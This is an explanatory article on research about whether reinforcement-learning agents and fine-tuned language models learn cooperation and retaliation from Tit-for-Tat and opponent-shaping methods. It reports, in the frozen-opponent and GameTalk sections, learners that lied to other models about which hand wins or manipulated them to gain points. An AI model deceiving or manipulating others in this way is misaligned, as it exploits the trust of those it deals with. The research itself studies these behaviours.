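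In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned, on average over ten training runs, a policy very close to Tit-for-Tat. In the game Coins, they cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates, and a greedy player could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a game where seven players harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Their best agent from ten runs scored 1.63 on a scale set by a random agent and a trained exploiter, and no other method scored above 0.94.

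Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move two learners away from it once they have settled there.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two players by adding one term for each other player. The learner's own past advantages enter each term in the same way, so the formula does not distinguish the player who did the harm from the rest. Tit-for-Tat has the same difficulty in larger groups, where defecting to punish one player can hurt everyone.

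### Reciprocal language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models in three ten-round games.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The game used the Axelrod payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game, so that the models would not simply repeat what they had read about it.
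- **Split No-Comm.** In each round the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, both players know all the values, and they cannot talk.
- **Trust and Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. They see each other's hands and requests after the round.

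In Trust and Split, both players do best over time if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever has the winning hand. If both ask for all ten coins, each gets five.

| Requests in a round | Winning hand | Losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The losing hand asks for nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both ask for everything | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |

Asking for everything with a losing hand gains 5 points. If the other player retaliates by doing the same in the next round, the first player loses 50 points if they then have the winning hand, or 25 on average. One round of retaliation is enough to deter a learner whose discount factor is above 0.2. The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is 2/3 under the Axelrod payoffs. Piche and colleagues used discount factors of 0.96 in Trust and Split and 0.9 in the other two games.

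Despite these incentives, ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, with each copy maximising its own points. All of them ended up near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust and Split, they reported their hands honestly and then both asked for all the coins.

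For Advantage Alignment, one model played both sides, and in half of the games its opponent was an earlier version of itself. This variety in opponents lowers the risk that both sides get stuck in defection. To calculate advantages, the researchers ran groups of games with identical random events and compared each game's payoff with the average of the others in its group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to play Tit-for-Tat. They cooperated fully with each other and with AllC, and lost only the first round to AllD. In Split No-Comm, they reached about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. The first version of the paper described their strategy there as closer to Grim, but the revised version includes a game in which an agent defected for two rounds after a defection and then cooperated again. In Trust and Split, the agents cooperated with each other and with cooperative partners,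 and almost always defected against greedy ones.

With β set to zero, which removes the added term but keeps the older opponents, the models did not learn to cooperate in any of three training runs, so variety among opponents was not enough. A very large β caused a different problem. The added term multiplies two quantities, so it is positive when both are negative, and agents could increase it by making moves that were bad for themselves.

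### Frozen opponents

Piche and colleagues then trained new learners against fixed opponents, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done. Each learner played Trust and Split and maximised only its own points.

The first opponent was an ordinary language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. A learner based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit it after about 150 training steps, and the gap in their payoffs kept growing. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and asked for most of the coins on that basis, and GPT-5 nano agreed. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of the cost. The revised paper adds three runs against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with public weights, and learners exploited it too. In one game printed in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false claim about the hands and reasoned about the arithmetic, but not about whether the other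 player might be lying.

The second opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. Learners in eight runs could not get ahead of it and learned to cooperate, because that was the only way to earn more. This result is the clearest parallel to training against Tit-for-Tat in a game that involves conversation. But the reciprocal agent had also practised this game for many rounds, while the OpenAI models had no training in it and used a low reasoning setting. Some of the agent's resistance to exploitation may therefore come from practice.

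Training such a teacher was also unreliable. Piche and colleagues trained eight agents with Advantage Alignment in each game. In Trust and Split, two of the eight ended up as greedy as agents that always defect. In Split No-Comm, two also stayed at the greedy payoff, and a third agent fell slightly short of the best payoff. One run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. The researchers attribute the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the models used to generate text and those used in training. This led to bad updates, and the models' language drifted until they often failed to follow the required answer format.

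For comparison, Piche and colleagues prompted a model to play Tit-for-Tat. For the prisoner's dilemma, they only had to say which letter to play first and which to copy afterwards. For Trust and Split, they first had to define cooperation as being honest about one's hand and asking for coins only when holding the winning one, and defection as lying and asking for everything.

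## What happened when language models were trained against it?

When researchers rewarded a small language model only for its own points, it learned to defect against Tit-for-Tat almost every time. The same model mostly cooperated when its reward followed a moral rule. Both results come from Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), the conference version of the paper that recommends Tit-for-Tat as a teacher. The defection is surprising because, under the study's payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat for any learner with a discount factor above 1/3.

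### Four rewards for one game

Developers usually give language models their values by training them on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which leaves the values unstated. Tennant and colleagues wrote the values into the reward instead. They chose the repeated prisoner's dilemma because learning agents tend to end up defecting against each other in it, while people often cooperate. The researchers think moral norms play a key part in that cooperation.

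The learner was Gemma2-2b-it, an openly available Google model with about two billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) for 1,000 episodes under each reward and repeated the runs with five random seeds. A short prompt gave the 4/3/1/0 payoffs in a table, both players' moves in the previous round and the points these had earned, but did not name the game. The researchers asked the model which action would bring the highest score and told it to answer only "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). Any other answer brought a penalty. The order of the two labels in the prompt varied at random.

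There were four rewards:

- **Game.** The model's own points in the round.
- **Deontological**, after duty-based ethics. A penalty of 3 for defecting when the opponent had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- **Utilitarian.** The two players' points added together.
- **Game and deontological.** The model's own points, with the same penalty of 3.

When rewarded only with game points, the model learned to defect. Under the deontological reward, it soon avoided defecting nearly 100% of the time after the opponent had cooperated, and it also came to prefer cooperation in general. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the mixed reward, the model cooperated in about half of all rounds but still avoided defecting after the opponent had cooperated.

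The prompt in every condition was to get the highest score, so under the two purely moral rewards the model learned to do something other than what it was prompted to do.

### Why the model defected

Tennant and colleagues write that the defecting policy "forms a Nash Equilibrium versus a TFT opponent", citing Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 paper. This is wrong for a patient player, who earns more against Tit-for-Tat by always cooperating. It is also wrong at any discount factor, because Tit-for-Tat is never the best reply to a player who always defects, since it loses a point by cooperating in the first round. Two players who both always defect are in equilibrium, which may be what Tennant and colleagues meant.

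The most likely explanation is that the learner was myopic, though this is an inference from how Tennant and colleagues defined their rewards and from the software they used. Each reward covers one move and, apart from the opponent's previous move, reflects only what happened in that round. They trained the model using Hugging Face's TRL library and proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected. The *TRL documentation* describes a training loop in which each step needs a prompt, the model's answer and a reward.

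The method has a discount factor, but it doesn't apply across rounds. In verl, another training library with code adapted from the same Hugging Face trainer, it applies to the tokens, or word pieces, within a single answer, and determines how much credit an early token gets for a score given at the end. Each answer in this experiment is one short label, so points from round 4 could count towards the round 3 move only if the researchers' own code added them to round 3's score. If it did, this explanation is wrong.

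Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, a learner that cooperates always scores 1 point less in the current round than if it had defected, while the two players' total is always 2 points higher. These differences determine which move each reward favours when only the current round counts. The next table compares that move with the best play for a patient learner. Its two middle columns show how much more the model earns in the current round by cooperating than by defecting.

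| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Best for a myopic learner | Best for a patient learner | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | Always defect | Always cooperate | Nearly always defect |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise no preference | The same | Cooperate |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Cooperate |
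| Game and deontological | +2 | −1 | Copy the opponent's last move | Always cooperate | Cooperate about half the time |

Myopic and patient learners would behave differently under two of the rewards, and both results match the myopic learner. The mixed reward gives the stronger evidence. Under it, a myopic learner does best by cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, which is Tit-for-Tat's own rule. Two Tit-for-Tat players who sometimes make random moves cooperate half the time in the long run. A patient learner would have cooperated throughout, since the penalty only makes defection even less attractive.

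Too little exploration could also leave a patient learner stuck in defection, as it does some Q-learners. That explanation fits the results with the game reward but fits those with the mixed reward poorly, because there the model cooperated and defected about equally often and so had plenty of experience of what followed each move. A preference for the label "action2" does not explain the defection either. Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels in one run with game points against Tit-for-Tat, and the difference they report is slightly more cooperation early on.

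### What the opponent contributed

Tennant and colleagues report that two copies of the language model trained against each other behaved much like a model trained against Tit-for-Tat under the game and deontological rewards, and defected slightly more under the utilitarian and mixed ones. Most of what the models learned must therefore come from something other than Tit-for-Tat's rule.

If the learner was myopic, it got no credit for the next round, which is the only place Tit-for-Tat's response to its move could affect it. The opponent would then matter only because its last move appears in the prompt. Under the game and utilitarian rewards, even that would make no difference, because the better move is the same whatever the opponent did.

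The paper's appendix repeats the four kinds of fine-tuning against three other fixed opponents: one that moves at random, one that always defects (AllD) and one that always cooperates (AllC). Tit-for-Tat is the only one of the four opponents that would reward a patient learner for cooperating, so a patient learner trained on game points should have cooperated more against it than against the others. The model learned to defect against Tit-for-Tat as well.

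The choice of opponent matters for the deontological reward because the penalty applies only after the opponent has cooperated. AllD never cooperates, so a learner facing it is never penalized and learns nothing from the penalty. AllC always cooperates. A random opponent cooperates and defects equally often, whatever the learner does, while Tit-for-Tat's mix of the two depends on the learner's own moves. For a myopic learner, a random opponent is therefore at least as good as Tit-for-Tat for teaching this norm.

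The norm also has a gap when the opponent is Tit-for-Tat, because it refers to the opponent's previous move while the points depend on the current one. A learner that copies the opponent's last move can fall into an echo with it.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | D | C | D | C | D |
| Learner's points | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty for the learner | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

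The learner exploits a cooperating opponent in rounds 2 and 4 and is never penalized, because the opponent had defected in the previous round each time. In round 3 the opponent has just cooperated, so the norm requires the learner to cooperate just as Tit-for-Tat retaliates. Cooperating in round 3 is the first of the two cooperative moves needed to end an echo, and the norm does not cover the second. The model trained on this norm kept cooperating, although the reward gave it no incentive to.

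### Unlearning and new games

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo a selfish habit. They trained the model on game points for the first 500 episodes, then on the deontological or the utilitarian reward for the other 500. The model partly gave up defection, but it cooperated less than a model trained on the moral reward from the start, which had twice as many episodes to learn it. In tests after training, however, the two played similarly. The moral reward varied a lot in the runs that switched to the utilitarian reward. Tennant and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian policy takes longer to learn, so the model's behaviour was unstable in the meantime.

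Tit-for-Tat's forgiveness may have helped with unlearning under the deontological reward, even if the learner was myopic. A model that always defects against Tit-for-Tat sees only defections in return, so it never incurs the 3-point penalty for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated. If play carries on from round to round, one chance cooperation changes this. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the next round while the model still defects, and in the round after that, the prompt shows an opponent who cooperated, so defecting again brings the penalty. Grim or AllD would have kept defecting, and the penalty would never have applied.

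After training, the researchers tested the models on four other two-player games, including the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and chicken. These prompts kept the training format but changed the payoff table. The researchers also tested the models on four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with prompts increasingly different from the training prompt, and on three prompts that had little to do with games and only called for an action. They conclude that some moral strategies learned on the prisoner's dilemma carry over to several of the other games.

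That is weak evidence of a general disposition. *MoralReason* (2025), a paper about training models to reason within a given ethical framework, objects that the training and test games are too alike to prove generalisation, and that the method shapes only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached a decision. The training prompt did tell the model to give no explanation. These tests might not distinguish a model that had learned a norm from one that had learned to prefer the cooperative cell of a payoff table.

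### One recipe, two results

The base model matters as well. The moralgym project has published fine-tuned models and their training recipe, which resembles the mixed reward. The model's reward is its own rescaled points, minus 0.75 if it defects after the opponent has cooperated. The payoffs change each episode, with values drawn from between 1 and 10 and ordered so that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The wording and layout of the prompt also change.

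The model plays against Tit-for-Tat, but each episode lasts only one move. Before choosing, the model reads an invented previous round, and the opponent cooperates in three-quarters of these rounds. Tit-for-Tat then copies the model's move from the invented round. Because the episode ends there, the model is deliberately trained only on its immediate payoff.

For such a learner, the reward favours defecting after defection, and it favours cooperating after cooperation as long as the rescaled gain from defecting is less than 0.75. The model card for a Mistral version compares it with a Gemma version trained with the same penalty and learning rate. The table gives each model's probability of cooperating after each of the four possible histories, with the model's own move listed first.

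| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma learned the rule that the reward favours. Tennant and colleagues used the same base model with the same kind of mixed reward, so this finding supports reading their half-and-half result as that of a myopic learner playing Tit-for-Tat.

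Mistral cooperated in 98% of the test rounds. Defecting after a defection would have given it a higher reward, so it had not learned the best policy when training stopped after 70 steps. Its few defections all came after mutual cooperation, one of the two cases where defecting is penalized.

A Q-learner with a table would not make this mistake for long, because it keeps a separate estimate for each situation. A language model uses the same weights for every situation. Three quarters of the invented histories taught cooperation, and Mistral may have extended the habit to the remaining quarter. Tennant and colleagues saw what looks like the same effect under the deontological reward, when models preferred to cooperate after a defection even though nothing was at stake. Mistral may also have been more inclined to cooperate before training. The card gives one set of figures for each model, so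 another run could come out differently.

Always cooperating is also a patient player's best reply to Tit-for-Tat, but Mistral cannot have learned it for that reason, because each episode lasted only one round.

### Where transfer came from

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the most direct test so far of whether training on games changes what a model does elsewhere. The researchers used moral rewards to fine-tune language models on numerical games whose text contained no moral language. The models then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments whose wording was unrelated to the games.

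The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the environment's complexity suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, a family that includes the prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, did not transfer.

In a typical public goods game, four players each decide how many tokens to put into a common pot, which then grows by 60% and is split equally. Each token brings its contributor 0.4 tokens and the whole group 1.6. Players therefore lose tokens by contributing but benefit the group, as they do by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they cannot reward or punish one particular player by contributing more or less.

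The difference in group size may explain the result. In a pairwise game, a model can do well by following a rule about its opponent's last move, but that rule is useless in an environment where there is no such move to respond to. In a public goods game, the model has to consider its effect on several others at once, which is closer to what avoiding harm requires. This explanation is speculative, and the two kinds of game also differ in other ways.

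In a 2026 funding proposal, Yves describes a similar obstacle. Yves trains language models with moral rewards, hoping to improve how groups of them manage a shared resource, but reports that transfer has not worked with single-turn training on two-player games. Yves also criticises Tennant and colleagues for using one fixed opponent and fixed payoffs. The criticism about the opponent is a little unfair, because their appendix includes other opponents.

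It also lists credit assignment over several rounds as an unsolved part of the project. The standard version of the training method gives every move in a game the same credit, based on the final result. Yves is testing versions that credit each move separately, including one that counts only the payoffs from that move onwards.

### Credit for the whole game

Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *GameTalk*, trained language models on entire conversations, with the reward at the end. One model learned while its opponent, also a language model, stayed fixed. The learner reasoned privately before each message or move.

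To find out which of the learner's messages affected the outcome, the researchers played a conversation up to some point and copied it several times. The learner wrote a new response in each copy, and the researchers ran each copy to the end. They compared the final results to see which response had led to the better outcome, then trained the model on that response only. This method gives an early move credit for everything that follows from it.

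This procedure would remove the myopia in the Tit-for-Tat experiments. Suppose the learner is playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with 4/3/1/0 payoffs, and we copy the game at round 3 so that the learner cooperates in one copy and defects in the other. The next table shows the learner's total points from round 3 to round 10.

| Learner's move in round 2 | Learner's moves from round 4 on | Cooperates in round 3 | Defects in round 3 |
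|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Always cooperate | 24 | 22 |
| Cooperate | Always defect | 13 | 11 |
| Defect | Always cooperate | 21 | 19 |
| Defect | Always defect | 10 | 8 |

Cooperating scores 2 points more than defecting in every row, because it loses 1 point in round 3 and gains 3 in round 4. Even a model that has only ever defected would gain from cooperating once. If the score covered only round 3, defecting would come out 1 point ahead in every row. Tit-for-Tat reacts within one round, so a simpler remedy would be to add the next round's points to each move's score.

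Conchello Vendrell and colleagues did not train language models against tit-for-tat, since the prisoner's dilemma is not among their three games, which are rock-paper-scissors, a game of two firms setting prices, and a bargaining game. In their first test, the learner played rock-paper-scissors but could not play paper, so it had to use the conversation to influence its opponent.

| Reward during training | Wins | Draws | Losses |
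|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Result of the game | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Also for predicting the opponent | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Also for influencing the opponent | 56% | 28% | 16% |

Training on the result alone more than doubled the learner's wins. Adding a reward for predicting the opponent's next move improved its predictions but erased most of the gain in play. A reward for influence measured how well the best possible move would do against the opponent's actual choices, so the learner could increase this reward by talking the opponent into a choice that was easy to beat. The learner's messages became terse and unnatural, but adding a reward for natural language fixed this without lowering the win rate.

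The handicapped learner improved by manipulating an opponent that did not adapt. Piche and colleagues' learners did much the same to a frozen OpenAI model, lying to it about which hand wins. Messages don't affect Tit-for-Tat, so a learner can get it to cooperate only by cooperating. Rewarding learners for the results of whole games would therefore probably teach them to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat and to exploit a teacher that is easier to manipulate.

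### Lessons passed on as text

Language models can also learn from games without weight changes, if the prompt includes what happened in the games. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* with a curriculum of progressively harder games. Four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played each other, with no fixed teacher.

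The full curriculum had four stages: a three-round prisoner's dilemma with two players, a three-round version with four players, a three-round public goods game, and a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next stage. They ran about thirty trials of each condition and compared payoffs in the final game.

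| Condition | Average payoff | Compared with no curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Final game only | 211.7 | |
| Short public goods game first | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | −27.4% |

The 27.4% loss is large compared with the variation between trials. The 6% loss is small enough to be chance.

The lessons seem to have lowered the payoffs. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the sequence of games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as "consider the options carefully", the average payoff rose to 251.1, above that of the group with no curriculum. They found what they call "learned pessimism" in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum, compared with less than 5% under neutral advice. One DeepSeek agent defected in the first round of the final game because the earlier stages had taught it to expect mutual defection.

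Defecting is the rational choice in a three-round prisoner's dilemma between players who know when it ends, so the early lessons were correct for those games but wrong for a longer game with punishment. Similarly, a myopic learner who meets Tit-for-Tat correctly learns that defecting is best in a single round, then keeps defecting in a repeated game where it is a mistake.

Pessimism is an incomplete explanation, though. Madmoun and Lahlou report 0% cooperation under both the full curriculum and the neutral advice, so more cooperation, at least as they measured it, can't explain the 63.5% higher payoff, but less spending on punishment might. In a separate experiment with the same final game, letting the models send a one-word message raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for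 exploitation and punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou did not try fine-tuning, lessons written by people, or a curriculum that starts with games in which cooperation is the rational choice.

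## Does playing against it teach an agent to retaliate?

Playing against Tit-for-Tat alone does not teach a learner to retaliate. A patient learner gets the highest payoff by always cooperating, even right after Tit-for-Tat defects, so if it learns the game well it becomes AllC. A myopic learner becomes AllD, which defects after cooperation as well as after defection. Retaliation gives a higher payoff only when the learner also meets players who would exploit a cooperator, or players who are learning too.

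### Why retaliation never pays against Tit-for-Tat

A Tit-for-Tat player that makes no mistakes defects only in the round after the learner has defected, so the learner never faces an unprovoked defection. A patient learner earns a lower total by answering Tit-for-Tat's defection with another than by cooperating, as the action values worked out earlier show.

The same holds for less patient learners, because Tit-for-Tat copies the learner's last move regardless of what it played itself. The best reply, whether that is to cooperate, defect or alternate, depends at most on the learner's own last move. Retaliating would mean responding to Tit-for-Tat's last move instead. At the few discount factors where two replies tie, retaliating can earn as much as not retaliating, but never more.

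This holds even if the teacher sometimes defects by accident. The teacher's next move still depends only on the learner's current move, so the learner should not retaliate.

The patient learner ends up playing AllC, which has no defence against AllD. Over 100 rounds under the Axelrod payoffs, AllD earns the temptation payoff in every round against AllC and wins 500 to 0, but it beats Tit-for-Tat by only 104 to 99. Training against Tit-for-Tat cannot favour a strategy for being able to defend itself in this way, because AllC and Tit-for-Tat both earn 300 points against it over the same 100 rounds.

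An agent that is punished for defecting doesn't necessarily learn to punish others. When Tit-for-Tat retaliates, the learner finds that defecting lowers its total reward, and it stops defecting. To learn to retaliate, it would need to gain by defecting against a player who had defected against it. Tennant and colleagues suggest that Tit-for-Tat can help a model understand retaliation, which is reasonable if they mean the model learns that other players retaliate.

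### How a trained learner might retaliate anyway

This argument describes a learner that has found the best move for every situation, and real learners often don't. A language model may already have a habit of retaliating. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned never cooperated after being exploited. If such a model cooperates with Tit-for-Tat from the start, it never faces a defection and so has no chance to unlearn the habit.

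Other learners may never reach the situations in which they would learn to forgive. Zhao and colleagues assume that players have some chance of reaching every situation, which is true if they always keep some randomness in their moves but not if they stop exploring.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a clear example, although the opponent is a copy of the learner. Without any exploration, two copies that share one table of estimates go from always defecting to playing win-stay, lose-shift. Their starting estimates overstate the value of cooperating. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting again, until it falls below the estimate for cooperating and both switch. After mutual cooperation the estimates still favor defecting, so the copies alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Alternating also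 lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, and eventually they keep cooperating.

The copies always make the same move, so neither ever exploits the other. Their final strategy would defect after being exploited, but only because their initial strategy did.

The same paper also trained a neural network against itself with some random moves, so one copy sometimes exploited the other. The network first learned to cooperate after being exploited, and started to defect in that situation only around iteration 6,000. It did learn to retaliate, but from an opponent that also played win-stay, lose-shift. When two such players make different moves, both defect once and then both cooperate.

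A designer can also reward conditional behaviour directly. Under Tennant and colleagues' mixed reward, a myopic learner earns most by copying the opponent's last move. The learner retaliates because of the reward, and it would learn this equally well against an opponent that moved at random.

These explanations predict different results in tests that a researcher could run.

| Possible source of the retaliation | Test | Expected result if this is the source |
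|---|---|---|
| An earlier habit | Measure how often the learner retaliates before training | About as often as afterwards |
| Situations the learner never reached | Start some training games just after a defection by Tit-for-Tat | Retaliation fades |
| The reward | Train with the same reward against a random opponent | The learner retaliates just as much |
| Tit-for-Tat itself | Train a patient learner on game points alone, with every situation visited | Retaliation appears and lasts |

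If the argument above is right, the last test would fail. A learner's score against Tit-for-Tat cannot replace these tests, because a player who never retaliates can score just as high as one who does. The researcher has to expose the learner to defections, for instance by playing it against AllD after training.

### Adding a defector to the pool

Suppose the learner's opponent in each match is equally likely to be Tit-for-Tat or AllD, and the learner does not know which. If the learner never defects first, only AllD will defect against it, and the best response is to defect. Retaliating gains the learner 99 points in a 100-round match against AllD and loses it nothing against Tit-for-Tat.

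Exploration makes this harder. If the learner defects at random and then cooperates, Tit-for-Tat punishes it by defecting in the second round, which then looks exactly like an attack by AllD. The table gives the learner's move first.

| What happened | Round before last | Last round | Best move now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat punished the learner | DC | CD | Cooperate |
| AllD attacked a cooperating learner | CD | CD | Defect |

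A learner that remembers one round has to treat a defection by AllD and a defection by Tit-for-Tat alike. If it always forgives, AllD exploits it, and if it always retaliates, it falls into an echo with Tit-for-Tat. Forgiving some of the time, as Generous Tit-for-Tat does, is a compromise. A learner that remembers two rounds can tell the two opponents apart, because AllD would not have cooperated in the round before last.

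The next table shows how this affects the score over 100 rounds under the Axelrod payoffs if the learner defects once at random, in round 3. The last strategy plays Tit-for-Tat but forgives a defection if, in the round before, it defected while its opponent cooperated.

| Learner's strategy | Rounds remembered | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against AllD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 0 | 104 | 100 | 102 |
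| AllC | 0 | 299 | 1 | 150 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 251 | 99 | 175 |
| Tit-for-Tat that accepts punishment | 2 | 299 | 99 | 199 |

Tit-for-Tat does better than AllC only if AllD makes up more than about a third of the pool. With fewer defectors and a little exploration, a learner with one round of memory may do better by always cooperating.

Retaliating against AllD limits the learner's losses but does not change how AllD plays. Some fixed opponents do stop defecting when the other player retaliates. TESTER, from Axelrod's second tournament, defects every other round against a player who doesn't retaliate, and that player averages 1.5 points a round. A player who retaliates against TESTER's opening defection gets cooperation instead, worth 3 points a round. A pool that includes TESTER therefore rewards the learner for using retaliation to stop an opponent from defecting.

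### Experiments with pools of fixed strategies

Harper and colleagues used a computer to tune their strategies against a large pool of opponents, many of which punish or exploit other players in different ways.

In *Learning through probing*, Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) trained a neural-network Q-learner against five fixed strategies. The learner saw the last four moves of both players. Over 100 rounds it earned 300 points against Tit-for-Tat and the same against each of two strategies that punish defection for longer. It earned 391.6 against a fourth strategy, Sneaky, which defects if the other player has cooperated three times in a row or has defected more often than cooperated. A player who always cooperates would earn almost nothing from Sneaky after the first few rounds. Alternating between cooperation and defection avoids both triggers and earns 400.

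The learner had therefore learned to respond to its opponent's behaviour, though against Sneaky it mostly learned to exploit its opponent. None of the five opponents always defected, so the scores do not measure how well the learner would have defended itself against AllD.

A second experiment by Anastassacos and Musolesi comes closer to answering that question. They put two Q-learners in a group where each played 20-round matches against randomly chosen opponents. On their own, the two learned to defect. With two Tit-for-Tat players in the group, the learners consistently cooperated with each other. When the group contained Sneaky, one learner became partly cooperative and earned almost nothing, while the other mostly defected. Adding two Tit-for-Tat players to this group reduced the defection, but one learner still took advantage of the other. One would expect this result if Tit-for-Tat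 taught the learners to cooperate but not to protect themselves.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used a much more varied pool of opponents. Their agents played 100-round games with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S. In half the games the opponent was another learning agent, and in the other half it was a fixed memory-one strategy with random probabilities of cooperating. An agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, but its network received the full history of the game as input.

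Defecting is the best reply to most of these random players. If they reacted only to the learner's last move, cooperating would be the best reply to only about one in eight of them, because it is best only when it raises their probability of cooperating by more than one half. Early in training, the agents defected heavily once they identified an opponent as a fixed strategy unlike Tit-for-Tat.

The learning agents ended up cooperating with one another, but they defected when they trained only against each other or knew from the start which opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy changes its play during the game in response to what it sees, so the opponent can influence it.

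They tested this explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to find a good reply to each within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, giving its opponent just enough reason to cooperate while taking the larger share of the points.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

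The last stage was less reliable with a standard training method than with the one Weis and colleagues designed. Some pairs trained with the standard method began to cooperate and then fell back into mutual defection.

### Opponents that learn

An opponent that is learning gives a player a stronger reason to retaliate, because punishment can change how it plays in later games. An ordinary learner misses this, since it treats its opponent's current strategy as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes it into account. As Zhao and colleagues describe the rule, the learner does not maximise its payoff against the opponent's present strategy. It maximises

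V(own strategy, opponent's strategy + η × the opponent's next learning step),

where V is the learner's expected payoff and η is the opponent's learning rate. The learning step is the change that would most quickly raise the opponent's own payoff, so it depends on the learner's strategy. When the learner works out how to improve, it therefore gets an extra term. That term is the effect of the learner's strategy on the opponent's step, multiplied by the effect of that step on the learner's payoff.

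A small example shows why the extra term favours reciprocity. Suppose the opponent cooperates half the time whatever happens, and the learner cooperates with probability *p* after a cooperation and *q* after a defection, both initially one half. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, each player's long-run average is 1 + 3 × (the other's rate of cooperation) − (its own rate). The opponent's payoff therefore changes by 3(*p* − *q*) − 1 per unit increase in its rate of cooperation. This is −1 at the start, so the opponent is about to learn to defect. The learner can prevent that only by making *p* larger than *q*.

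The next table shows how fast the learner's payoff changes as it raises each probability, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Probability the learner raises | Ordinary learner | Learner that looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after a cooperation (*p*) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cooperating after a defection (*q*) | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The ordinary learner lowers both *p* and *q* and moves towards AllD. The learner that looks ahead raises *p* and lowers *q*, which moves it towards Tit-for-Tat. Retaliating benefits this learner because it stops the opponent from learning to defect.

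LOLA agents that trained against each other learned Tit-for-Tat with high probability when each agent's policy was a table of five probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that neural network agents often failed to learn it and ended up always defecting. This happens because LOLA measures a learning step by how much the network's weights change, so one step can leave two networks that played identically, but had different weights, playing quite differently. Their method, proximal LOLA (POLA), instead limits how much each player's probabilities of cooperating can change. Networks that play alike then receive nearly the same update, and the agents learn reciprocity more reliably.

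### Planning for the best reply

Both methods look only a few learning steps ahead, but a real opponent may take many more. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an agent against an approximation of the opponent's best reply. In the paper's larger experiments, this opponent, called the "detective", is a neural network. It simulates the agent's play from the current position to estimate how the agent would behave, then chooses a move. During training, the agent accounts for how changing its own strategy would change the detective's moves.

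Aghajohari and colleagues first tested the idea on a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. For the detective, they used a search through all the opponent's possible moves. The agent learned Tit-for-Tat only when it also trained against itself. Without self-play, it learned to defect first and then copy its opponent's previous move.

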